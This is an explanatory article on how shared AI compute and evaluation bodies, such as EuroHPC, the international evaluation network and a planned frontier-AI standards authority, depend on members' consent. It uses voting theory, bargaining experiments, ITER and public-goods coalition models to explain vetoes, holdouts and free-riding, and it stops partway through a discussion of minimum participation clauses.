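# Shared AI Compute and Evaluation Bodies That Depend on Their Members' Consent

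## What are shared AI compute and evaluation bodies, and where does consent enter?

A shared AI compute body is an organisation through which several parties pay for, control or use the same computing capacity. An AI evaluation body tests AI systems for more than one party, or sets the methods by which others test them. Governments run some of these bodies and AI firms run others, but members seldom give them much power to compel. A government can withhold money from a plan it dislikes, and a firm can refuse to hand over its system for a test. What a body can do therefore depends on what its members have agreed to and when they had to agree. For example, a firm may accept a duty to be tested when it joins, or the body may have to seek its permission before every test.

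### Compute, and why parties pool it

Compute is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train, run and test AI systems. At the scale of the most advanced systems, it is very expensive. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the necessary clusters of chips as available to only a handful of firms and states. A university, a small company or a mid-sized country that wants to work at that scale has to rent capacity from an owner or build it with others.

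Members of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing organisation, build computing infrastructure together. They now plan "AI gigafactories", very large AI computing sites, under a January 2026 amendment to EuroHPC's founding law (available on EUR-Lex). The EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and one or more participating countries must at least match that payment. A consortium that runs the site covers the remaining investment and the running costs. If the EU pays the full 17% and the countries only match it, the consortium must provide 66% of the capital. Each site therefore needs the agreement of the EU, at least one participating country and a consortium before it can be built.

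When one member uses an hour on a chip, no other member can use that hour. Garrido-Merchán, following the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, calls such resources subtractable. A shared compute body has to ration its hours, and because it can meter them, it can refuse them to a party that has not paid. Under the gigafactory rules, the EU and each country get access time in proportion to what they put in. A published test method, however, can be read by anyone, which invites free-riding, or benefiting from a joint effort without contributing a share.

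### Why an evaluator needs the developer

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. The evaluator writes tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and scores how the model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) performs on them, usually over many attempts. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test for cyber, biological and "deception" or agentic risks, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

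Before release, a model normally runs on machines that its developer owns or rents, and outsiders cannot query it without the developer's permission. After release, anyone can buy access, but only to the model with its safety filters on. To test what the model could do for someone who bypassed the filters, an evaluator needs a version without them. Only the developer can supply that version, as well as training records and logs of internal incidents. "Model access" can mean anything from ordinary queries to internal versions, safeguards and records, so two evaluators who both have "access" may be examining very different things.

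Open-weight models are a partial exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, so an evaluator can run tests without asking. It still needs enough compute to run the model, and it cannot see the developer's records.

Testing that begins with developers' consent could later become mandatory. Under Hassabis's plan, firms would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them would become a condition of deployment in the United States. For now, participation is voluntary. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, agreed to permit some independent testing by signing a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and nobody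 had yet explained how the signatories' promises would be enforced.

A body that only develops evaluation methods does not need access to models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from ten members, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, describes a December 2025 meeting of the network at which participants looked for best practice in automated evaluations and reached a "preliminary consensus". A developer cannot stop this work by withholding its model, but evaluating that model with the agreed method still requires access to it.

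### Six points at which a party can refuse

A member, or a party that might become one, may have to give its consent at six points:

1. Joining the body, which may also require the existing members to accept the applicant.
2. Paying, whether a yearly fee or a share of one particular machine.
3. Taking a common decision, such as buying chips or adopting a test.
4. Admitting a further member or enlarging the facility, either of which changes what the existing members' shares are worth.
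5. Opening its own model or machines to the others.
6. Leaving.

A party that declines to join, or that keeps its own model closed, decides only for itself. But when members vote on a purchase or a new member, one refusal may stop everyone. Refusing to pay falls between these cases, because the member decides only about its own budget, but the others may be unable to continue without its money.

Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if every member votes for it. Under consensus, it passes if no member formally objects. Both rules give every member a veto, the power to stop a decision that the others want. A qualified majority is a voting threshold above one half, counted by members, by contributions or by both, and it may give some members a veto but not others. An opt-out lets a member stay out of one activity while remaining in the body, whereas exit ends its membership.

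"Consensus" is also used more loosely to mean that specialists found common ground. NIST uses it this way when it reports a preliminary consensus among evaluators, as does UK AISI when it describes the network's meetings as consensus-building. Readers can't tell from either phrase whether a single institute could have blocked the outcome.

### An invented body with five members

Suppose three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and two governments, Northland and Southland, run a joint cluster for testing AI models. The cluster is in Northland and costs €100 million a year, of which each member pays €20 million. The director proposes to buy more chips for €50 million, or €10 million per member.

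Cedar votes against the purchase. That blocks it under unanimity, as a formal objection would under consensus. If the members had instead agreed that four votes out of five suffice, the purchase would go ahead. Cedar may sincerely think the chips are a waste. Or it may want them but refuse to agree until the others promise it first use, which would make it a holdout, a party that withholds agreement to get better terms even though it would gain from the deal. The other four will find it hard to tell which is true, and the voting rule applies the same way in both cases.

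Now suppose that Cedar abstains. The purchase goes through under consensus, because Cedar hasn't objected, but fails under unanimity as defined above, because it has only four of the five votes it needs. Not voting can also count against a proposal under majority rules, depending on which votes are included in the total. EuroHPC's 2021 statutes, also on EUR-Lex, include the votes of absent members for most decisions, so a country that stays away from such a vote makes the threshold harder to reach, much as if it had voted no.

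Southland raises no objection either, so the decision passes, but its parliament will not release its €10 million share. The remaining members can pay €12.5 million each, buy only €40 million worth of chips, or cancel the purchase. If they go ahead and keep the new chips for themselves, Southland has opted out and the chips have become an opt-in programme, which is an activity inside the body that only the members who choose it pay for and control. If nobody will cover the gap and the supplier will not sell a smaller lot, the purchase fails, and withholding the money has had the same effect on the other four as a veto, although no rulebook would list it as one.

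Birch has voted for everything and paid on time, but it declines to submit its new model for testing. The other members can pass a resolution demanding the model by four votes to one, but the resolution alone doesn't entitle them to it. They would have a claim to the model only if Birch had accepted a duty to submit it when it joined, or if a law required it to, and even then somebody would have to enforce the claim. Birch's refusal is narrower than a veto, because the body can go on testing models from Alder and Cedar. That testing may not continue, though, since those two may have agreed to it on the understanding that Birch would be tested as well. Northland has a comparable power over the cluster it hosts, because it could refuse entry to Southland's engineers.

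Finally, Alder withdraws. It needs nobody's permission, but the terms of exit determine who pays. Under EuroHPC's statutes, a member may leave on six months' notice but stays bound by obligations that the organisation approved or incurred before the notice. If the invented body had the same clause, Alder would still owe its €10 million for the chips if it gave notice the day after the vote on them, but would owe none of it if it gave notice the day before. Either way, the yearly bill for each of the other four members rises from €20 million to €25 million, if the cluster costs as much to run as before. Even a member without a veto can therefore put pressure on the others by threatening to leave.

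Admission has the opposite effect. If a third government joins on equal terms, each member's fee falls to about €16.7 million, and its share of the testing time falls from a fifth to a sixth. Northland may welcome the lower fee while Cedar worries about longer waits for testing. Under unanimity, Cedar's objection alone can keep the newcomer out.

### Strict at one point, loose at another

A body can use different voting rules for different decisions, and many do. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives several examples. The World Bank's main lending arm decides most matters by a simple majority of weighted votes, but needs 75% to increase its capital and 85% to amend its articles. ITER, the international fusion-energy project, weights votes by contribution but requires unanimity for its budget and for new members. The overview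 is a self-described rough note that takes much of its information from conversations with language models, so the exact thresholds are worth checking before relying on them. Forethought's general conclusion that the strictest rules apply to money, security and amendments is plausible.

EuroHPC's statutes are a firmer source, and their consent requirements vary just as much. A country can leave simply by giving notice. To join, a country needs the EU's vote and at least half the votes of the participating countries, so no single country can keep it out. On general matters, the board seeks consensus first and votes if that fails, so a single objecting country can do little more than delay a decision. The EU can block any decision because it holds half of all votes.

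In votes on tenders to buy a particular supercomputer, the EU holds half the votes, and the countries share the other half in proportion to their contributions to that machine. A decision needs 75% of the total. Even with the EU's support, a tender therefore needs half of the countries' votes, so a country that supplies more than half of the countries' contributions can block it alone. A country that has contributed nothing to the machine has no vote on the tender. EuroHPC's private members, which are industry associations, may attend and speak at board meetings but cannot vote.

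Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission and the countries that fund a gigafactory must approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise security concerns, as well as any substantial change of ownership or control that affects their interests. The consortium otherwise runs the site independently.

### Four real bodies compared

The governments' network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose mission statement describes the members as technical organisations. The UK government later announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the members had changed the network's name, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. In industry, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety and common standards for the most advanced models.

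The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is still a plan. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The tentative name and most of the detail come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the firms modelled the body on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, and have not said what enforcement powers it would have. A fuller Chinese-language account by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the working group had not decided who may join or whether the body should run tests itself.

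| Body | Members | What they share | What needs consent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | The EU and participating countries; industry associations without a vote | Supercomputers, planned AI gigafactories, and time on both | Joining, funding a gigafactory, board decisions, sensitive outside access; leaving takes only notice | EUR-Lex |
| Governments' evaluation network | Government institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU | Methods and good practice for evaluation | Agreement on common practice | UK AISI |
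| Frontier Model Forum | AI firms | Work on safety and industry standards | Joining; xAI was still outside in July 2026 | TechCentral |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Standards for testing before release, for incident reports and for auditors | The founders' agreement to set it up; terms of membership and enforcement still open | Stan |

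## What does it gain and cost to give every member a veto?

In the invented five-member body, Cedar's veto protects it from paying €10 million for chips it may not want. The other four members lose out whenever Cedar blocks a purchase they all favour. The American economists Buchanan and Tullock built a general theory of voting rules on this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing which future votes would go against him.

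### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* divides the costs of collective decisions into two parts. "External costs" are the losses a member expects from decisions the others take against its wishes. They fall as the rule requires more votes, and reach zero under unanimity because any member can block a decision that would harm it. "Decision-making costs" are the time and effort spent reaching agreement, plus the value of good deals the members fail to make. These rise with each extra vote required, steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

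Suppose one member of the invented body expects the yearly costs below, in millions of euros, under each possible rule for buying equipment. The figures are made up, and only their general pattern comes from Buchanan and Tullock.

| Votes needed out of five | Losses from being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
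| 4 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

This member should prefer a rule of four votes out of five. But suppose the body is deciding whether its firms must hand over their models' trained parameters, and the possible losses are ten times as large. The member's total cost is now 50 with four votes out of five and still 30 with unanimity, so it should prefer unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock reach the same conclusion about decisions that alter property rights: a member may accept a great deal of bargaining to keep its veto over them. Their theory supports requiring unanimity for some decisions and fewer votes for others.

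One objection is that unanimity kills projects that help many members a lot and hurt a few slightly. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), reply that the winners could compensate the losers. If four members each gain €10 million from the chips and Cedar loses €2 million, the four can pay Cedar €3 million and everyone comes out ahead. That is correct, but it assumes that the four know how much Cedar would lose, and Cedar has a reason to exaggerate its loss once it expects compensation.

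### Why bodies that cannot enforce their votes choose unanimity

Buchanan and Tullock assume that a member who loses a vote will comply with the result, but often nobody can force a sovereign government to do so. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (working paper 2003, journal article 2006), Maggi and Morelli ask which voting rule can survive without outside enforcement.

In their model, members face a long series of proposals for joint action, and an action works only if everyone takes part. All members get the same benefit from it, but each has a private cost, which may be lower or higher than the benefit. The members vote, and then each decides whether to do what the vote requires. If any member doesn't, cooperation ends for good.

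Suppose a successful action brings each of three governments €10 million and costs each of them either €5 million or €15 million, with equal odds and independently of the others. When two have low costs and one has high costs, acting together brings in €30 million and costs €25 million, so the group gains even though one member loses. A two-thirds rule lets the group act in these cases, while unanimity lets the high-cost member block it. As a result, each proposal is worth €1.25 million to the average member under the two-thirds rule and half as much under unanimity.

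The trouble is that the outvoted government loses €5 million if it complies and nothing if it stays at home. It will comply only if the cooperation it would forfeit is worth at least €5 million. In the notation of the paper, the condition is

θ_H − B ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × U(q)

where θ_H is the high cost, B is the benefit, U(q) is the average value of a proposal under voting rule q, and δ is the weight that a member gives to the next decision relative to the present one. If δ is 0.8, future cooperation is worth four times €1.25 million, which is exactly €5 million, and the two-thirds rule barely holds. If δ is 0.7, future cooperation is worth only about €2.9 million and the outvoted government defects. Unanimity survives at any value of δ, because it never asks a member to act against its own interest.

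A high δ can mean that a government is patient, that it expects to stay in power, or that the body makes decisions often. Maggi and Morelli therefore expect majority rule in busy organisations with stable member governments. They also expect it where members tend to want the same things. Such members might find unanimity easy, but they also gain more from cooperating, so they have more to lose by defecting.

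In the model, requiring nine votes out of ten instead of six leaves fewer members outvoted, but each outvoted member is as tempted to defect as before. Only unanimity removes that temptation, so a body in the model should use either its ideal majority or unanimity, not a threshold in between. If some issues matter much more than others, it may do best with unanimity for the important ones and a majority for the rest.

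The historical pattern fits reasonably well with the idea that organisations require unanimity because enforcement is weak. Maggi and Morelli point out that the European Union moved from unanimity to majority voting in several policy areas, as did the International Standards Organization in the 1970s. They find it hard to name a body that moved from majority voting to unanimity. Forethought's overview cites a dataset of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, in which smaller and security-related bodies were more likely to use unanimity. But Buchanan and Tullock would also predict much of this, since small groups reach agreement more easily, so we can't conclude from the pattern that weak enforcement is the reason.

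The threat in the model is also hard to believe, because after one defection the members would all be better off forgiving it and starting again. Maggi and Morelli concede this and suggest expelling the offender instead. But expulsion is a poor threat when the offender hosts the machine or is the only maker of a part. If a court can enforce the members' contract, this argument for unanimity largely disappears.

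### How often would everyone agree?

Suppose each member agrees to a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all n members agree is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% with three members, 60% with ten (the size of the governments' evaluation network) and 25% with 27 (the number of countries in the European Union). If seven votes out of ten are enough, the proposal passes about 99.9% of the time. Under unanimity, a ten-member body would pass nine proposals in ten only if each member agreed about 99% of the time.

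Real members don't decide independently, and some of the links between them make agreement easier. They read the same reports and often want the same things. If they always voted the same way, a proposal would pass 95% of the time however many members the body had. Whoever drafts the proposal can also find out who objects and soften the text before the vote.

Members with a veto may let through a proposal they dislike. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models a member who can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. An opponent stands aside if it would lose more in future cooperation than it would gain by blocking the proposal now. The minutes then show the same agreement as if it had been mildly in favour. A long run of decisions without a veto is therefore weak evidence that the members are content.

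Other links between members' decisions make agreement harder. A member who knows that the others can't proceed without it has a reason to reject a proposal it would otherwise accept, so the figure of 0.95 isn't fixed. It may also block a proposal it likes to win a concession on something else. The simple calculation is therefore useful mainly as a warning about the size of the membership, and can't predict how often a particular body will deadlock.

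### Holding out for a better share

If the chips in the €50 million purchase are worth €15 million to each of the five members, and each pays €10 million, then each gains €5 million and the group gains €25 million. If four votes suffice and Cedar demands a special payment, the other four can buy the chips without its vote. If the purchase needs all five votes, Cedar could demand almost all of the others' combined gain of €20 million, and they would still be slightly better off paying than going without the chips.

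Buchanan and Tullock argue that each voter under unanimity has "a monopoly of an essential resource", his own consent. Agreement is harder when several members use that monopoly at once. If Cedar and Birch each insist on €15 million of a €25 million gain, no deal can satisfy both, and a purchase that would have benefited all five members fails.

Buchanan and Tullock add that larger groups make stubbornness easier. When two parties bargain, each knows that its refusal alone will ruin the deal. With three or more, each feels less responsible for the outcome and is less sure that its own concession would secure a deal. Majority rule weakens the monopoly because a winning coalition can replace a member who asks too much.

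A member can make its demand more credible by committing in advance to refuse anything less, as when a minister promises parliament to accept nothing below a certain sum. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study such promises in a model where each one binds with some probability. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player wants to depart) in which the group wastes part of the gain. Efficient equilibria also exist, but only if the group is small enough and the promises are likely enough to bind. Firmer promises can help, plausibly because a player who expects the others' promises to hold will be more careful about making an excessive demand.

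### The veto protects whatever happens when nobody agrees

Suppose ten governments jointly test a new AI model before release, and each independently approves of it with probability 0.95. If release needs all ten votes, the chance of release is about 60%. If instead the developer may release the model unless all ten vote to block it, the chance of a block is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. Both rules require unanimity, but the first favours the most cautious government, while the second favours the developer and the most permissive government. Anyone who designs such a body therefore has to decide what happens when members fail to agree, because the effect of the voting threshold depends on it.

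Who benefits from a veto over the budget depends on what happens when the members can't agree on a new one. If last year's budget continues, a member that wants to freeze spending can do so by objecting. If all funding stops, an objection can no longer keep spending at its current level, and the member that could best survive a shutdown has the advantage.

A rule that requires unanimity for release may approve dangerous models more often than one would expect. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) recounts a result by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that requiring a jury to be unanimous can make it more likely to convict an innocent defendant. A strategic juror reasons that his vote matters only if all the others have voted to convict, presumably because they saw strong evidence, so he discounts his own doubts. A tester who is the last to vote on a model could reason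 in the same way. The result applies where members share a goal but have different information, and this reasoning would not stop a government from vetoing a release it opposes for reasons of its own.

In Van Elteren and Kleshnina's account of the pull towards existing arrangements, each member has a limit on how demanding a proposal it will let pass. The lowest limit binds the whole group, however enthusiastic the other members are.

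They then examined the meetings at which states govern Antarctica by consensus. Of the 1,595 working papers that governments had submitted since 1991, 366 proposed to amend an existing arrangement or create a new one. Of the proposed amendments, 80% led to a text adopted at the same meeting, compared with 38% of the proposals for new arrangements. In 2025, for example, the parties adopted a revised management plan for one emperor penguin colony but continued to disagree about special protection for the species.

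The gap is large, but the veto may not be its only cause. New arrangements are usually harder to draft than revisions, and a majority might also have postponed many of them. When a new proposal produced no text at the first meeting, the record more often shows a deferral or an agreement without a formal instrument than a rejection.

In 1988 the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a lasting form of this problem, which he called the joint-decision trap. He compared the European Community with West Germany's federal system. In both, central policy needed the agreement of the governments it affected. When that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so, a policy that serves the group badly can survive for decades, because every replacement would hurt a member with a veto. The members can't easily relax the voting rule either, since those who benefit from their vetoes can veto the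 change. The European Union's later moves to majority voting show that members can escape the trap, but they had to agree to those moves unanimously.

### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers change the voting rule and hold everything else fixed, which is rarely possible with historical cases. Miller and Vanberg recruited 48 Oxford students and put them in groups of three to divide £20. Every student proposed a division, all three voted on each proposal, and a random draw picked the proposal that counted. If it failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. For half the students, a proposal needed two of the three votes to pass, and for the other half it needed all three. The students played 15 games with changing partners, and the experimenters paid them for one game.

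In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. This is partly because three yes votes are harder to collect than two, but individual students also rejected some offers more often under unanimity. Theory predicts that a player offered about 30% of the money should be roughly indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Students rejected such offers 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. For more generous offers, the voting rule made no detectable difference.

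Unanimity also gave the students the protection that Buchanan and Tullock had predicted. In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three quarters of proposals gave one of the three players nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each player at least 30%.

The delay cost little by comparison. A failed first round cost the group £2, so at these failure rates the expected loss was about 60 pence under unanimity and 26 pence under majority rule. A student who feared being left with nothing might willingly accept the higher expected loss. In a real body, whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how much a delay costs, and waiting a year for chips that quickly become outdated could cost far more than 10% of their value.

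In a follow-up experiment reported in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) varied the size of the group. Proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules, and unanimity caused more delay than majority rule at either size. But the extra delay from unanimity was no greater in the larger groups. This surprised Miller and Vanberg, and it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that members vote independently, which implies that unanimity becomes rapidly harder to reach as members join.

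Before the members of a shared compute body have a fixed sum to split, they have to pay for the machine. Banks, Plott and Porter (1988), in *An Experimental Analysis of Unanimity in Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, studied how groups fund a public good, which benefits everyone in the group whether or not they paid for it. They compared direct contributions with a kind of auction, and ran each with and without a unanimity requirement. When direct contributions required unanimity, players saw everyone's offers and then voted on whether to go ahead. The auction did better than direct contributions, and adding unanimity made both less efficient.

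*Ex Interim Voting*, a later experiment by Nicklisch and Fischer, complicates that finding. It also let players see all contributions before voting on whether to provide the good. If the vote failed, players got their money back minus a fee. Contributions were highest under unanimity, though the results for overall efficiency were mixed. A veto can reassure a contributor that the others will not take its money while giving little themselves, but it also lets any member cancel the project.

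Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe proposed a rule, majority with veto power, to keep the protection of a veto while reducing deadlock. A proposal passes if a majority supports it and nobody uses a veto, so a member can vote no without blocking it. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* summarises their 2018 article as arguing that this rule beats unanimity when members sometimes have a private reason to oppose one of the options. The three economists also tested the idea in the laboratory, and a column published by the World Economic Forum (2015) reports "strong support" for a version they describe as unanimity with constructive abstention.

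The earlier arithmetic suggests when the rule would help. Suppose that each of ten members votes no 5% of the time merely because its own evidence looks unfavourable. Unanimity then stops 40% of proposals. If the doubters vote no without using their vetoes, a majority rule passes nearly all proposals, and a member that faces serious harm can still stop the decision. But if the no votes come from holdouts, they'll use their vetoes and 40% of proposals will still fail. The rule should therefore be more useful to evaluators who disagree about evidence than to governments bargaining over costs.

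Researchers have recently run similar games with AI agents instead of students. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), agents with conflicting interests enacted a change in 15 of 24 runs under majority rule, but in only 2 of 24 under unanimity. Both changes that passed under unanimity benefited everyone, and unanimity reduced "harmful exclusion" (the paper's term) by 41.7 percentage points across the paper's 18 games. These results point in the same direction as those with people, though language models were trained on a great deal of text about bargaining and may be reproducing it.

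It is uncertain how far these results apply to governments and large firms. Miller and Vanberg warn that their players could do little except vote, whereas real negotiators talk, lobby and consult the people they represent. They suspect that letting players state demands in advance would lengthen the delays under unanimity. Their students also earned only about £10 each and met new partners in every game. Governments in a standing body deal with each other for decades, so a reputation for obstruction can hurt them and one for toughness can help them. The finding that a veto makes people harder to satisfy seems likely to hold outside the laboratory, but the gap of 17 percentage points in the passage rate is not a forecast for other groups.

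Speed is not always a benefit. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites theoretical work in which majority rule leads groups to settle too early, when the sum to be divided was about to grow. Members of the majority may take a deal now because they fear losing their place in the coalition. This risk matters for a body buying computing equipment, whose price and performance change quickly.

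### ITER, a large machine with seven owners

ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Like a shared computing cluster, the reactor is an expensive machine that several governments pay for and one member hosts, so ITER is a useful test of the theory.

Forethought's overview puts the European Union's share of the weighted votes at about 45%, against about 10% for any other member. If a simple majority of those votes decided everything, the European Union would need only one partner to outvote the other five. The members prevent this by requiring unanimity for the decisions that could hurt them most. Besides the budget and new members, the overview lists changes to how the members share costs, the choice of director-general, the rules of procedure, amendments and the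 adoption of the weighted voting system itself.

Buchanan and Tullock would predict most of that list, because a member outvoted on cost-sharing could face a very large bill. It also fits Maggi and Morelli's model. The members supply most of the reactor as finished components, so a member that lost a vote and stopped delivering could delay the whole machine. ITER also meets one condition of Scharpf's trap, since amendments require unanimity and a single member can therefore keep the vetoes in place.

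If seven members each independently approved a budget 95% of the time, it would pass at the first vote about 70% of the time, and the chance of ten budgets in a row doing so would be about 3%. ITER's seven members have nonetheless kept building for well over a decade. They evidently adjust proposals or withhold objections far more often than independent voters would, perhaps because each has already spent so much on the project.

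The project is still very late. In July 2024 ITER's management proposed starting research operations in 2034; the previous schedule had aimed for a first plasma in 2025. It estimated the additional cost at about €5 billion and blamed part of the delay on the pandemic and defects in large components. An outside assessment in 2013 had already criticised the project's management and urged a quicker change of director-general. The new director-general took office in March 2015. The appointment needs every member's consent, which may have lengthened the wait, but finding a suitable candidate would take time under any voting rule.

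Unanimity explains some unknown part of ITER's delay, and probably not the largest part. It could not have caused the cracked pipes or the factory closures during the pandemic, but it can slow the response if members argue for months about who pays for repairs. Measuring that effect would require a record of the proposals that a single member blocked or postponed, with the cost of each delay, and there is no second ITER under majority rule to compare it with.

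Winning the members' consent at the founding may have delayed the project more than any later vote. Governments wanted their own industries to gain experience and contracts, so they divided the work of manufacturing the reactor among themselves. Parts from different continents now have to fit together on one site, and when they don't, the project is delayed even though no one has cast a veto. Moving the council to majority voting would not change that division of work.

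## When can parties enjoy the benefits without paying?

How far a party can free-ride depends on which benefit it wants. In the invented body, the other four members could keep the new chips for themselves when Southland's parliament withheld its €10 million. But if they used those chips to write a better test for dangerous hacking skills and then published it, Southland could run the test without having paid for any of it. If the test helped Alder catch a fault before release, people in Southland would be safer too.

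### What a body can withhold

An excludable benefit is one that a body can withhold from those who don't pay, such as metered computing time, a vote, or a confidential test result. But nobody can withhold a published test method, a fall in accidents, or the trust that a whole industry enjoys when its products seem safe.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) defines a good as collective if either non-payers can't feasibly be kept from it or serving one more party costs little or nothing. A published test meets both conditions, and computing time meets neither. A confidential report on a model meets only the second, because another copy is free but the evaluation body can decline to send one.

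Free-riding should therefore be a smaller problem for shared compute than for shared evaluation. Governments have to pay for hours on a shared cluster, so their disputes will mostly be about the price, their shares and the location. But they can get some of the benefit of safer AI systems by waiting for others to do the testing.

The contrast is not complete, because a cluster also produces research and trained engineers, and both can move to countries that did not pay for them. An evaluation body can exclude non-payers from more of its work by keeping its methods and findings secret, but a warning about a dangerous flaw does the most good when every developer acts on it. Published tests also need upkeep, and free-riders use the tests without contributing to it. Garrido-Merchán points out that copying a dataset does not use it up, but somebody has to host and document it. Similarly, somebody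 has to keep replacing a test's tasks as developers learn them.

Firms also contribute more than money to an evaluation body. If Birch submits its model, it uses engineers' time, may have to delay a release, and risks an embarrassing result. If it stays out while Alder and Cedar submit theirs, it avoids all of that and still gains from the public's greater trust in AI firms.

### Ten parties and a stable coalition of four

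Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what countries can achieve by treaty when no third party can enforce it. His approach fits any joint effort whose benefits reach outsiders. In its simplest form, each party either pays a fixed sum or pays nothing. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) also use this form in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*.

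Suppose each of ten identical parties can fund a set of tests for €3.5 million, and each set brings all ten parties a benefit of €1 million, whether or not they paid. No party will pay alone, because it would spend €3.5 million to get €1 million. If all ten pay, each receives €10 million in benefits and nets €6.5 million. Parties may form a coalition, whose members all pay if that leaves them better off than if none of them did. In a coalition of s members, each nets (s − 3.5) million euros, so a coalition needs at least four members to gain by paying.

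| Coalition size | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | A member that left would net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (paying would bring −0.5, so nobody pays) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | none left | 9 |

A coalition is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The coalition of four meets both conditions. If a member left, the remaining three would each lose 0.5 by continuing to pay, so they would stop, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.5. An outsider already gets 4 without paying, and would net only 1.5 if it joined as the fifth payer.

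No other coalition that pays is stable. With five or more members, any member can leave without stopping the project. The leaver saves its payment of 3.5 and loses a benefit of 1, so it gains 2.5. With three members, an outsider would want to join, because joining would start the tests and leave the outsider 0.5 better off. Coalitions of one or two may persist, but they do nothing.

The ten parties together gain €26 million from the coalition of four, compared with €65 million if everyone paid. The four that pay for the tests gain €0.5 million each, while the six that stay out gain €4 million each. The model doesn't determine which parties join, and every party would rather be one of the six. McEvoy's *Not It* studies the resulting contest, in which a party benefits from opting out early and leaving the others to pay.

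In this model, cheaper tests attract fewer payers, and participation is broad only when there is little to gain from it. If the cost falls to 1.5, two parties are enough to make paying worthwhile, so the stable coalition shrinks to two and produces a total gain of 17 out of a possible 85. If the cost rises to 8.5, nine parties join and produce 13.5 out of a possible 15.

A chapter on environmental treaties from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, reports a similar result from a richer version of Barrett's model, in which each country chooses how much pollution to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. With ten countries, three sign. Their agreement raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200 units, about 12% of the possible gain, since full cooperation would bring 200,000. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from no countries to all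 of them sign, so it would be a mistake to treat four out of ten as a forecast. The only conclusion the chapter describes as robust is that these agreements achieve little when many countries are involved.

### A clause that everyone must join

A minimum participation clause makes an agreement take effect only once a stated number or set of parties has joined. Suppose the ten parties agree that nobody pays unless all ten sign. A party that expects the other nine to sign will sign too, because it gets 6.5 if it signs and 0 if it refuses, since its refusal would stop the tests. Signing is also safe, because the party pays nothing if another refuses.

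Governments often use such clauses. McEvoy and colleagues give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which needed ratification by 55 parties that accounted for at least 55% of 1990 emissions. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed ratification by 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of the consumption of the chemicals concerned, and a convention on the north-east Atlantic needed ratification by all of its parties. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, cite data showing that almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause. In a model by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, countries know they will be tempted to free-ride and still choose to bind themselves with such a clause, though the resulting coalition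 may leave some countries out.

If one party refuses anyway, the other nine are supposed to abandon the tests under the clause and get nothing. But if they drop the clause and go ahead, each nets 5.5. The refuser can work this out too. If it expects them to go ahead, it will refuse, because it would get 9 by refusing and only 6.5 by signing.

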